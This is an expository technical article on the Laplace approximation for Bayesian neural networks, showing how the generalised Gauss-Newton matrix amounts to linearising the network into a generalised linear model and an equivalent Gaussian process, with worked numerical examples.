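# Linearised neural networks as generalised linear models and Gaussian processes

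## Bayesian neural networks and the Laplace approximation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training searches for weights that fit a set of examples. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, and so a single prediction for each input. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, and the spread of that distribution gives a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network of useful size. The Laplace approximation, one of the oldest and least computationally demanding substitutes, is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

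Around 2019, several researchers noticed that this Gaussian is closely tied to a simpler model, the first-order Taylor expansion of the trained network in its weights. This expansion gives a generalised linear model, and with a Gaussian distribution on the weights, that model is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

### The network as a probability model

Write the network as f(x, θ), where x is the input (the pixel values of an image, say) and θ is the vector of all P weights. The output is a vector of C real numbers. In regression, where the aim is to predict a quantity, these numbers can serve directly as the prediction. In classification they are unbounded scores, and an inverse link function g⁻¹ turns them into probabilities. In both cases the rule is

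E[y] = g⁻¹(f(x, θ)),

so the inverse link gives the mean of the target y. For two classes the usual choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. For C classes it is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum.

A mean alone does not make a probability model. The likelihood supplies the rest: it is the probability of the observed targets for given weights. If the N training examples are independent, it is a product over them,

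p(D | θ) = p(y₁ | f(x₁, θ)) × … × p(y_N | f(x_N, θ)),

where D stands for the training data. Familiar loss functions are negative logarithms of familiar likelihoods. Gaussian noise around the output gives the squared error, and the Bernoulli and categorical distributions give the cross-entropy loss of classification. In a master's thesis, Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, treats all of these as members of one family, with densities of the form h(y) exp(yᵀf − A(f)). The function A makes the probabilities sum to one. Its first derivative is the inverse link, and its second derivative is the variance of y under the model.

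The first derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the output f is therefore a residual, the observed target minus the predicted mean. The negative second derivative, written Λ here, is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the Gaussian case, both also include a factor of 1/σ², where σ² is the noise variance.

| Likelihood | Task | Inverse link | Residual | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
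| Gaussian | regression | f | (y − f)/σ² | 1/σ² |
| Bernoulli | two classes | p = sigmoid(f) | y − p | p(1 − p) |
| Categorical | C classes | p = softmax(f) | y − p | diag(p) − ppᵀ |

In regression Λ is a constant. In classification it depends on the prediction. For two classes, it is 0.25 when the output is 0 (a predicted probability of 0.5) and about 0.10 when the output is 2 (a predicted probability of 0.88).

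The other ingredient is a prior, a distribution over the weights before seeing any data. Almost everyone uses a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S0 = δ⁻¹I, where I is the identity matrix and δ is the prior precision. Up to a constant, its log density is −(δ/2)‖θ‖², which is the penalty on large weights that practitioners call weight decay. A prior precision of δ corresponds to a weight-decay factor of δ/N, because training usually minimises an average over the N examples, whereas Bayes' rule uses a sum (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020, *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*). Immer's thesis presents the Gaussian as a fairly agnostic default, because it is hard to state in advance what a network's weights should look like. The prior is used both as a regulariser during training and as a distribution when averaging over weights, and a value of δ that suits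 the first use may not suit the second.

### Two integrals

Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, the probability of the data with the weights integrated out:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ.

To predict the target y at a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive distribution:

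p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | f(x, θ)) p(θ | D) dθ.

Both integrals run over all P weights. If f were linear in θ and both the noise and the prior were Gaussian, the exponent inside each integral would be quadratic in θ, and a standard formula would give both integrals. In a network, the weights pass through layers of nonlinear functions, so the exponent is no longer quadratic. Titterington gives the same reason for the lack of a convenient closed form in *Bayesian Methods For Neural Networks And Related Models*. Evaluating the integrals on a grid is also infeasible, even for small networks. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units for a one-dimensional regression problem. It has 151 weights including biases, so a grid with only ten values per weight would need 10¹⁵¹ evaluations.

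Several methods avoid this problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample weights from the posterior without computing the evidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, judge them more faithful than faster methods, but computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of these methods, often serves as the reference answer on small problems. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In its common mean-field form, the family consists of Gaussians with independent weights, so training learns a mean and a variance for each weight.

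Ordinary deep learning avoids the integrals altogether. The evidence does not depend on θ, so the peak of the posterior is also the peak of likelihood times prior, and finding a peak needs only optimisation. The weights at the peak are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate:

θ_MAP = argmax over θ of [ log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) ].

Training with weight decay seeks this point estimate. Finding it takes relatively little computation, and it usually predicts well, but a single point does not show how many other weight settings would have fitted the data nearly as well.

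### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation recovers some of that information from the shape of the posterior around its peak. Let ℓ(θ) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ), and let θ* be the MAP estimate. A second-order Taylor expansion around θ* has a constant term, a gradient term and a curvature term. The gradient is zero at a maximum, which leaves

ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ*) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

where H is the Hessian, the P by P matrix of second derivatives, of −ℓ at θ*. Exponentiating both sides gives

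p(D, θ) ≈ p(D, θ*) exp( −½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) ).

As a function of θ, the right-hand side is a Gaussian bell without its normalising constant, and the integral of such a bell is a standard result. Integrating over θ therefore yields an approximate evidence,

p(D) ≈ p(D, θ*) (2π)^(P/2) det(H)^(−1/2),

and dividing by it yields an approximate posterior,

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, H⁻¹).

The covariance is the inverse of the curvature H, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the posterior falls steeply and the weights are well determined, and wide in flat directions. H is the sum of the prior precision matrix S0⁻¹ and the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, summed over the data.

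Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10, and a model with one weight θ gives the probability of heads as sigmoid(θ). The prior on θ has precision δ = 1. The MAP estimate solves 8 − 10·sigmoid(θ) − θ = 0, which gives θ* ≈ 0.90 and a probability of heads of 0.71, lower than the observed 0.8 because of the prior. Each toss contributes curvature Λ = 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.21, so H ≈ 2.06 + 1 = 3.06, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√3.06 ≈ 0.57. One standard deviation either side of θ* covers probabilities of heads from about 0.58 to 0.81.

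The same coin illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process that generates the data, so it remains however much data is collected. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation of θ would shrink to about 0.08, but the next toss would still have about an 80% chance of heads. In a Bayesian neural network, the posterior over the weights represents epistemic uncertainty and the likelihood represents aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as epistemic or aleatoric depending on the model class and the input features.

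The Gaussian approximation depends only on the posterior's height and curvature at one point, so it can miss skewness, other peaks, or a sudden drop nearby. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay expected the approximation to become more accurate as data accumulate, by the central limit theorem. There is less reason to expect this for modern networks, where the weights often outnumber the examples and the data leave many directions in weight space undetermined.

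H is also difficult to use in practice. For a million weights it has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes in single precision. Training also rarely stops exactly at a maximum, and Immer's thesis points out that H may not be positive definite where it does stop, in which case H⁻¹ is not a valid covariance. The usual remedy for the second problem is the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix, which keeps only the part of the likelihood's curvature that involves first derivatives of the network.

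The obvious way to predict with the Gaussian is to draw many weight vectors from it, run the network with each, and average the resulting probabilities. Foong and colleagues call this Sampled Laplace.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) describes uncertainty about a function directly, rather than through uncertainty about weights. It is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A GP is completely determined by its mean function m(x), which gives the expected value at each input, and its kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. With the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) for one-dimensional inputs, function values have correlation 0.61 at inputs one unit apart and about 0.01 at inputs three units apart, so an observation is informative about nearby function values and almost irrelevant to distant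 ones. For a model with C outputs, the kernel returns a C by C matrix. The posterior over functions has a closed form if the observations have Gaussian noise, but not with a classification likelihood, for which the Laplace approximation is again one of the standard methods.

### From MacKay to the linearised model

Laplace's method has been used for neural networks since the early 1990s. David MacKay defended his doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (MacKay, 1992), in December 1991, and published the approach for networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992). He wanted error bars on weights and outputs, and a principled way to set weight decay and compare architectures by their evidence. His networks were small enough to use the full Hessian, though Immer and colleagues note that he also suggested a matrix close to the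 GGN. Foresee and Hagan applied a Gauss-Newton version to regression networks in 1997.

The method then gained a poor reputation. In a 2001 Cambridge thesis, Neil Lawrence reported that it underfits badly, meaning that its averaged predictions match even the training data poorly. Foong and colleagues, who cite that thesis, saw the same underfitting with Sampled Laplace on their one-dimensional problem, and left the method out of their plot because its error bars would have filled the whole figure.

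Interest in the Laplace approximation revived in 2018 with Ritter, Botev and Barber's *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*. They approximated the curvature with Kronecker products, which build a large matrix from two small ones. Their method works on a trained network without retraining it, and it gave better uncertainty estimates than dropout or a Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance. They still made predictions by sampling weights for the original network, and according to Foong and colleagues they had to take extra steps to limit underfitting.

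In 2019, Foong and colleagues kept the Laplace posterior for regression but made predictions with the network's linear expansion around the trained weights, a procedure they traced back to MacKay. It did much better than Sampled Laplace on standard regression benchmarks. In the same year, Emtiyaz Khan, Alexander Immer, Ehsan Abedi and Maciej Korzepa related approximate inference in networks to Gaussian processes, again for Gaussian likelihoods only. Immer's thesis, supervised by Khan, followed in July 2020. The paper by Immer and colleagues, which also covers classification, appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at AISTATS in 2021.

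Foong and colleagues reasonably called their result surprising, since linearising the network adds a second approximation to one that already worked badly, which one would expect to make it worse. The puzzle is easier to approach by starting with the posterior. A Gaussian over the weights is the exact posterior of a model whose log joint probability is quadratic in those weights. A network with nonlinear hidden layers is not such a model, so the Gaussian that the Laplace approximation produces must be the exact posterior of a different one. Immer and colleagues start from this observation and ask which model that is.

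## How linearisation turns a network into a generalised linear model

Linearisation replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights. The GGN matrix is the exact curvature of this linearised network. Immer and colleagues therefore argue that using the matrix in effect replaces the original network with the linearised one, although practitioners mostly treat it as a computational fix for the Hessian.

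### The Hessian in two parts

The Gaussian prior adds only the constant matrix S0⁻¹ to the curvature H, so the difficulty lies in the log-likelihood. Its value for one training example (x, y) depends on the weights only through the C outputs f(x, θ), and the chain rule gives the gradient

∇ log p(y | f(x, θ)) = J(x)ᵀ r.

Here r is the residual, and J(x) is the Jacobian, the C by P matrix whose entry in row c and column i is the derivative of output c with respect to weight i. Both factors change with the weights, so differentiating their product gives two terms:

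∇² log p(y | f(x, θ)) = Σ_c r_c ∇²f_c(x, θ) − J(x)ᵀ Λ J(x).

The sum over outputs is the residual term. For each output, it multiplies the P by P matrix of the network's second derivatives by that output's residual. The other term comes from the change in the residual as the outputs change, and contains only the network's first derivatives and the small C by C matrix Λ.

The residual term is the expensive one. A network with ten outputs and a million weights has 10¹³ second derivatives for every training example. For networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, z), Immer adds that the second derivatives do not exist everywhere. The GGN approximation drops the residual term and sums the rest over the training data:

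G = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ).

Adding the prior precision and inverting gives the Laplace-GGN posterior,

q(θ) = N(θ*, (G + S0⁻¹)⁻¹).

As before, Λ is 1/σ² for squared loss, p(1 − p) for the sigmoid and diag(p) − ppᵀ for the softmax. With three classes and p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the softmax matrix has 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09 on its diagonal. Its off-diagonal entries are −0.14 for classes one and two, −0.07 for one and three, and −0.02 for two and three. Each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to all three scores leaves the softmax unchanged.

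None of these matrices can have a negative eigenvalue. For any vector v, vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v is the variance of the entries of v when p gives their probabilities, and a variance is never negative. G has no negative eigenvalues either, because uᵀJᵀΛJu = (Ju)ᵀΛ(Ju). With a prior precision of δ, every eigenvalue of G + S0⁻¹ is at least δ, so this sum is always invertible, even if training stopped at a point that is not a maximum. The GGN matrix has become a common default for this reason, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses it throughout.

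None of the three formulas for Λ contains the target y. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on curvature matrices, uses this fact to connect the GGN matrix with the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix is the expected curvature when the targets are drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. Under that distribution the residual averages to zero, so the residual term disappears, leaving exactly the GGN matrix.

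### A network with two weights

A very small network makes both matrices easy to write out. It has one input x, one hidden unit with no nonlinearity, an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b:

f(x; a, b) = a·b·x.

The output is a straight line in x, but it is not linear in the weights, because they multiply each other. Suppose there is one observation, x = 1 and y = 1.5, with noise variance 1 and prior precision δ = 0.5. Up to a constant, the log joint probability is

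ℓ(a, b) = −½(1.5 − ab)² − ¼(a² + b²).

The derivative of the log joint probability with respect to a is (1.5 − ab)b − 0.5a. At a = b = 1 this is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and by symmetry the derivative with respect to b is also zero. This point is a MAP estimate, with a fitted slope of 1 and a residual of 0.5. The point a = b = −1 gives the same slope and log joint probability, so the posterior has two equally high peaks.

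At θ* = (1, 1) and x = 1, the derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are b = 1 and a = 1, so J = (1, 1) and JᵀΛJ is a 2 by 2 matrix of ones. The network's only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals x = 1. Multiplied by the residual, it adds 0.5 to each off-diagonal entry of the log-likelihood's Hessian. The full Hessian of the negative log joint therefore has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 on the diagonal and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 off it. The GGN precision omits the second-derivative term, so it has 1.5 on the diagonal and 1 off it.

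| Matrix at a = b = 1 | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Eigenvalue, a and b rising together | Eigenvalue, a rising as b falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GGN precision | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance from the full Hessian | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GGN posterior covariance | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The two Gaussians differ most in the direction where a rises as b falls, and the GGN variance is twice as large in that direction. Setting a = 1 + t and b = 1 − t gives a slope of 1 − t², which is further from the target of 1.5. This change is second order in t, so only the residual term captures it, not the GGN matrix.

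For the same network, the exact Hessian is unusable at a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero. It has 0.5 on the diagonal and −1.5 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −1 and its inverse is not a covariance. The Jacobian is also zero there, so the GGN precision equals the prior precision, with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 off it. This is a valid precision matrix, but it contains no information about the data.

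### Two reasons for dropping the residual term

Two conditions are commonly used to justify dropping the residual term. The term is zero if every residual is zero or if the network's second derivatives with respect to its weights are all zero.

Zero residuals would mean that the network predicts every training target perfectly. Immer and colleagues reject this as unrealistic and undesirable, because a perfect fit to noisy data is overfitting. In classification, the residuals cannot be exactly zero, because a sigmoid or softmax probability reaches 0 or 1 only when the scores are infinite. But a network that fits its training data very well has small residuals, so the term that the GGN matrix omits is small as long as the second derivatives are moderate, and the GGN matrix is then numerically close to the Hessian.

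A network with trainable hidden layers is not linear in its weights either. Even a·b·x, which is linear in each weight separately, has a nonzero mixed derivative. But replacing the network with its first-order expansion gives a model that is linear in the weights by construction, whereas making the residuals vanish requires changing the data or overfitting it. Immer and colleagues therefore define the GGN approximation as linearisation, following Martens and Sutskever's 2011 work on optimisation.

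Differentiating the loss twice and discarding the network's second derivatives always gives the same GGN matrix as linearising the network first and then taking the ordinary Hessian. Dangel and colleagues describe both methods and check this on the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x₁)² + α(x₂ − x₁²)², a standard test problem for optimisers which can be written as a sum of two squared residuals. Both methods give the same matrix, which differs from the true Hessian in a single entry, by 4α(x₁² − x₂). This difference vanishes on the curve x₂ = x₁², where the residual containing the nonlinear term is zero.

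### The linearised network

The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around θ*:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*).

Putting it in place of the network, with the same likelihood, prior and data, gives a new log joint probability:

ℓ_GLM(θ) = Σₙ log p(yₙ | f_lin(xₙ, θ)) + log p(θ).

This is a generalised linear model (GLM), a model that passes a linear function of its parameters through an inverse link to obtain the mean of the target. Logistic regression, in which the probability is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of features, is the best-known example. To see the linearised network in this form, separate the part that depends on θ from the part that does not:

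f_lin(x, θ) = J(x)θ + ( f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ* ).

The part in brackets is a known offset for each input. The columns of the Jacobian J(x) are the features, one per weight. In an ordinary GLM a person chooses the features, but here they come from training and then stay fixed. Immer describes the Jacobian as a local feature map.

These features are usually complicated functions of the input. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(wⱼx), the feature for the output weight vⱼ is tanh(wⱼx), the activation of hidden unit j. The feature for the hidden weight wⱼ is vⱼ x (1 − tanh²(wⱼx)), which is large only where unit j is not saturated and x is not close to 0. The linearised network is a weighted sum of these features plus the offset, so it can represent nonlinear functions of x even though it is linear in θ.

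In the two-weight network, the expansion around a = b = 1 is

f_lin(x; a, b) = x + x(a − 1) + x(b − 1) = x(a + b − 1).

Both features equal x. The original network outputs f(x) = x for every pair of weights on the hyperbola ab = 1. The linearised network does so for every pair on the line a + b = 2, which is tangent to that hyperbola at (1, 1). The pair a = 2, b = 0.5 gives a slope of 1 in the original network but 1.5 in the linearised one.

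Immer requires only that f be differentiable once in its parameters, so the derivation also applies to functions other than neural networks. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) applies the same interpretation to kernel machines whose weights form a network of small tensors.

### Convexity and the matching Hessian

Since f_lin has no second derivatives in θ, the Hessian of the GLM's negative log joint has no residual term at all. It is exactly

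Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λ(f_lin(xₙ, θ)) J(xₙ) + S0⁻¹,

where the notation shows that Λ now depends on the linearised output. This matrix is positive definite at every θ, so the objective is convex and has one optimum. The original network offers no such guarantee. In the two-weight example its log joint has two maxima and a saddle point at the origin, while the linearised log joint,

−½(2.5 − a − b)² − ¼(a² + b²),

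has a single maximum at a = b = 1.

At θ = θ*, the linearised and original networks have the same outputs and Jacobian, and therefore the same residuals and Λ. The Hessian above then becomes G + S0⁻¹, the GGN precision of the original network. The gradients of the two log joints are also equal at θ*, so if θ* is a stationary point of the original log joint, it is also a stationary point of the GLM's, and by convexity it is the GLM's MAP estimate. A Laplace approximation of the GLM at θ* therefore has the same mean and covariance as the network's Laplace-GGN posterior.

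Away from θ*, the Hessians may differ. In classification, the GLM's own curvature also changes, because Λ depends on the prediction. In regression, Λ is constant, so the GLM's log joint is exactly quadratic.

The GLM also shows which weight directions the data can inform. Each example adds a matrix of rank at most C to G, or C − 1 with a softmax. With a softmax and 50,000 images in ten classes, G has rank at most 450,000, so a network with ten million weights has at least 9.5 million independent directions in which the linearised outputs on the training inputs do not change. The posterior variance in these directions is exactly the prior variance, 1/δ. The two-weight example has one such direction, in which a rises as b falls, and its variance in the table is 2, which is 1/δ for δ = 0.5. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*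 (2026), builds a posterior from this split alone, with unit variance in the directions that leave the outputs unchanged to first order and zero variance in the others.

Critics of Bayesian deep learning object that an independent Gaussian prior on each weight of a deep network has no clear meaning. Immer replies that in the Laplace-GGN approximation the prior acts as a distribution only in the GLM, where a Gaussian prior is common and easy to justify. This only partly answers the objection, because the same prior also regularises the network during training and so influences θ* and therefore the GLM's features.

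### Changing the model and approximating its posterior

Earlier work, such as that of Ritter and colleagues, combined the GGN and Laplace approximations into one method for approximating a network's posterior. Immer and colleagues separate the two. The GGN approximation amounts to linearising the network, which changes the model, and Laplace's method then approximates the posterior of the changed model. Other inference methods could replace Laplace's method in the second step.

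| Stage | Function in the likelihood | Posterior over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | f(x, θ) | No closed form, often several peaks |
| After linearisation | f_lin(x, θ) | Exactly Gaussian in regression; one peak but not Gaussian in classification |
| After Laplace or Gaussian variational inference | f_lin(x, θ) | Gaussian |

In regression, the last stage adds no error because the exact posterior of the linearised model is already Gaussian, and it is the same Gaussian that Laplace-GGN gives. In the two-weight example, the Gaussian centred at (1, 1) misses one of the two peaks of the network's posterior, but it is the exact posterior of the linearised model, x(a + b − 1).

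Classification needs one more step, because the GLM's log joint is concave but not quadratic. Immer proves that the Laplace-GGN posterior is the exact posterior of a linear regression in which a Gaussian likelihood with covariance Λ replaces the classification likelihood. The two likelihoods have the same mean and covariance at θ*.

The matrix G is the same under either definition, so the algebra does not force the GLM interpretation. One can still treat q(θ) as an approximation to the original network's posterior, and it is a good one if the residuals are small and the weights stay close to θ*. The argument for the GLM interpretation is that it needs neither assumption. The Gaussian is exactly or nearly right for the linearised model under conditions that one can check, whereas its accuracy for the network depends on the second derivatives, which nobody has computed.

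Separating the two operations also clarifies variational inference. Laplace's method takes the precision from the curvature at one point, whereas Gaussian variational inference, at its optimum, uses the curvature averaged over the Gaussian itself. To estimate this average, an algorithm has to combine sampling with linearisation, and the order matters:

- Variational online generalised Gauss-Newton, an existing algorithm, draws several weight vectors from the current Gaussian and linearises the network separately at each one. It needs new Jacobians for every sample, and each update involves several local linear models.
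- The linearised Gaussian variational approximation, which Immer introduces in the thesis, linearises the network once at the current mean and draws the samples inside the resulting GLM. It needs one set of Jacobians per update, however many samples it draws.

Both algorithms use the GGN approximation and return a Gaussian, but only the second does all of its inference in a single GLM at each step.

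### Refining the posterior inside the GLM

The two models have the same MAP estimate only if training has reached a stationary point, which it rarely does exactly. Otherwise, the optimum of the GLM built at the final weights lies elsewhere. Posterior refinement, as Immer and colleagues define it, keeps the linearisation point and the features J(x) fixed and continues inference in the GLM until it finds that optimum.

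For regression one step is enough. With a zero-mean prior, the GLM's posterior mean is

μ = θ* + (G + δI)⁻¹ ( Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ rₙ − δθ* ).

The expression in the last brackets is the gradient of the network's log joint at θ*, so μ equals θ* when training has converged. If training of the two-weight network had stopped early, at a = b = 0.9, the output at x = 1 would be 0.81, the residual 0.69 and the Jacobian (0.9, 0.9). Each component of the gradient would be 0.9 × 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.171, and the GGN precision in the direction where both weights rise together would be 1.62 + 0.5 = 2.12. The refined weights would therefore be 0.9 + 0.171/2.12 ≈ 0.98 each, close but not equal to the network's MAP estimate of 1. They differ because refinement finds the optimum of the GLM built at 0.9, which does not include the curvature of the original network.

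With a classification likelihood, each such step changes the outputs, and therefore Λ and the residuals, so one repeats the step with the updated values. This is the classical procedure for fitting GLMs by solving a sequence of weighted least-squares problems. One can instead optimise ℓ_GLM with a gradient-based method, and because the problem is convex, a suitable optimiser converges to the same optimum. A Laplace approximation at that optimum then gives a refined Gaussian centred at the new weights, with Λ evaluated there. One can also fit the Gaussian by variational inference.

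Immer and colleagues tested both versions on small classification datasets from the UCI repository, using networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units. After 10,000 steps of ordinary training, they ran 1,000 iterations in the GLM for the Laplace version or 250 for the variational version. Refinement improved predictions on some of the datasets.

Refinement is hard to use on larger networks because it needs the Jacobians. A gradient step in the GLM takes about C times as many operations as a step of ordinary training, and the gap is wider in practice because deep learning software computes full Jacobians slowly. Computing them once and storing them avoids the repeated work but requires storing N × P × C numbers. For the UCI digits dataset, with about 1,260 training examples, ten classes and 6,310 weights in the two-layer network, this is about 79 million numbers, or 0.3 gigabytes in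 single precision. For 50,000 images, ten classes and a million weights, it is two terabytes. Immer and colleagues therefore refined only the small models, and on image datasets they used the Laplace-GGN posterior at the trained weights without refinement.

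## The equivalent Gaussian process and its kernel

So far we have treated the linearised network as a model of its weights θ. Because the likelihood depends on θ only through the outputs, we can model the outputs directly instead. This gives a Gaussian process and requires no further approximation.

### Why a linear model with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process

Take any function that is linear in its weights, apart from a known offset:

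h(x) = a(x) + Φ(x)w, with w ~ N(m0, S0).

Here a(x) is the offset, and Φ(x) is a matrix of features with one row per output and one column per weight. For any finite set of inputs, we can stack the function values into one long vector h. Stacking the offsets and feature matrices in the same way gives h = a + Φw.

A vector is jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of its entries is Gaussian. A weighted sum of the entries of h is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of w. Since w is jointly Gaussian, that sum is Gaussian too. The values of h at any finite set of inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a GP. Its mean function and kernel follow directly:

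E[h(x)] = a(x) + Φ(x)m0,

Cov[h(x), h(x′)] = Φ(x) E[(w − m0)(w − m0)ᵀ] Φ(x′)ᵀ = Φ(x) S0 Φ(x′)ᵀ.

The covariance between two function values depends only on their two inputs, so considering a third input does not change the joint distribution of the two values. In the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), Rasmussen and Williams point out that the definition of a GP requires this consistency, and that any model whose covariances come from a kernel has it automatically.

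For example, the straight line w₁ + w₂x with independent standard normal weights has kernel 1 + xx′. Its values at x = 0 and x = 2 have variances 1 and 5 and covariance 1. These numbers and the zero means are enough to predict either value from the other, without using the intercept or slope.

### The mean and kernel of the linearised network

The linearised network has this form, with offset f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ* and features J(x). Substituting them gives the prior mean and kernel that Immer and colleagues state:

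m(x) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(m0 − θ*),

k(x, x′) = J(x) S0 J(x′)ᵀ.

With one output and the usual prior covariance δ⁻¹I, the kernel is a sum over the weights, (1/δ) Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ. A weight adds a positive term if raising it moves the outputs at x and x′ in the same direction, a negative term if it moves them in opposite directions, and nothing if it affects only one of them. The outputs at two inputs are therefore strongly correlated when they depend on the same weights in similar ways.

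The architecture and the trained weights determine the kernel's shape. For the network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(wⱼx), the kernel is

k(x, x′) = (1/δ) Σⱼ [ tanh(wⱼx) tanh(wⱼx′) + vⱼ² x x′ (1 − tanh²(wⱼx))(1 − tanh²(wⱼx′)) ].

Far from the origin the hidden units saturate and the second product vanishes, so the prior variance k(x, x) levels off at the number of hidden units divided by δ. The two-weight network a·b·x has no such nonlinearity. At a = b = 1 its Jacobian is (x, x), and with δ = 0.5 the prior covariance is 2I, so

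k(x, x′) = 2xx′ + 2xx′ = 4xx′.

Its prior variance, 4x², grows without limit.

With m0 = 0, the prior mean is f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ*, the linearised network evaluated at zero weights. This can look odd, as in the two-weight example, where it is x − 2x = −x, the negative of the trained function. More generally, if multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the network's output by cᴸ, as in a network of L layers of rectified linear units without biases, then J(x)θ* equals L·f(x, θ*) and the prior mean is −(L − 1) f(x, θ*).

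The original network has a different prior over functions. With independent zero-mean weights, a·b·x has mean 0 at every input, while the linearised model has mean −x. The linearised model's prior also depends on the training targets, because m and k both contain θ*, which was fitted to those targets. It is therefore not a prior in the strict sense, although it is used as one in Bayes' rule.

### Conditioning on the data

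The posterior is simplest for regression with one output. Let K be the N by N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, Kₓ the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, and m the vector of prior means at the training inputs. The targets y are function values plus noise of variance σ², so their covariance matrix is M = K + σ²I, and their covariance with f(x) is Kₓ.

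Now consider the quantity u = f(x) − Kₓ M⁻¹ y. Its covariance with y is Kₓ − Kₓ M⁻¹ M = 0. All these variables are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance means that u is independent of y, and observing the targets does not change its distribution. Given y, then, f(x) is u plus a known number, and its posterior is Gaussian with

mean m(x) + Kₓ M⁻¹ (y − m),

variance k(x, x) − Kₓ M⁻¹ Kₓᵀ.

The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a reduction that depends only on where the training inputs are, not on the target values.

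The two-weight example has one observation, y = 1.5 at x = 1, with σ² = 1. So K = 4, M = 5, and the target exceeds the prior mean by 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5. At x = 2 the prior mean is −2, the prior variance is 16 and Kₓ = 8. The posterior mean is −2 + (8/5) × 2.5 = 2, and the posterior variance is 16 − 64/5 = 3.2.

The weights give the same answer by a different calculation. The output is linear in θ, and the posterior covariance of θ is (G + S0⁻¹)⁻¹, so the variance of the output is

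J(x) (G + S0⁻¹)⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ.

For the two-weight network, this covariance matrix has 1.2 on its diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, and J(2) = (2, 2), so the variance is 4 × (1.2 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 1.2) = 3.2. The mean is f(2, θ*) = 2.

The Woodbury identity, a standard result on matrix inverses, shows that the two calculations always agree. Write J without an argument for the Jacobians of all training inputs stacked on top of each other, and L for the matrix with the curvatures Λₙ along its diagonal. Then G = JᵀLJ and K = J S0 Jᵀ, and the identity is

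(S0⁻¹ + JᵀLJ)⁻¹ = S0 − S0Jᵀ (K + L⁻¹)⁻¹ J S0.

To check it, multiply the right-hand side by S0⁻¹ + JᵀLJ. With M = K + L⁻¹, the product is

I + Jᵀ [ L − (I + LK) M⁻¹ ] J S0.

Since I + LK = L(L⁻¹ + K) = LM, the bracket is L − L = 0 and only the identity matrix remains. Multiplying the Woodbury identity by J(x) on the left and J(x)ᵀ on the right turns the weight-space variance into k(x, x) − Kₓ M⁻¹ Kₓᵀ. The weight-space formula inverts a P by P matrix and the function-space formula an N by N one, so which takes less computation depends on whether there are more weights or more examples.

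### Why the posterior mean is the network's own output

In the two-weight example the posterior mean at x = 2 is exactly what the trained network predicts. This holds for every network at its MAP estimate, and the reason is the condition that the gradient of the log joint is zero there:

Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ rₙ = S0⁻¹(θ* − m0).

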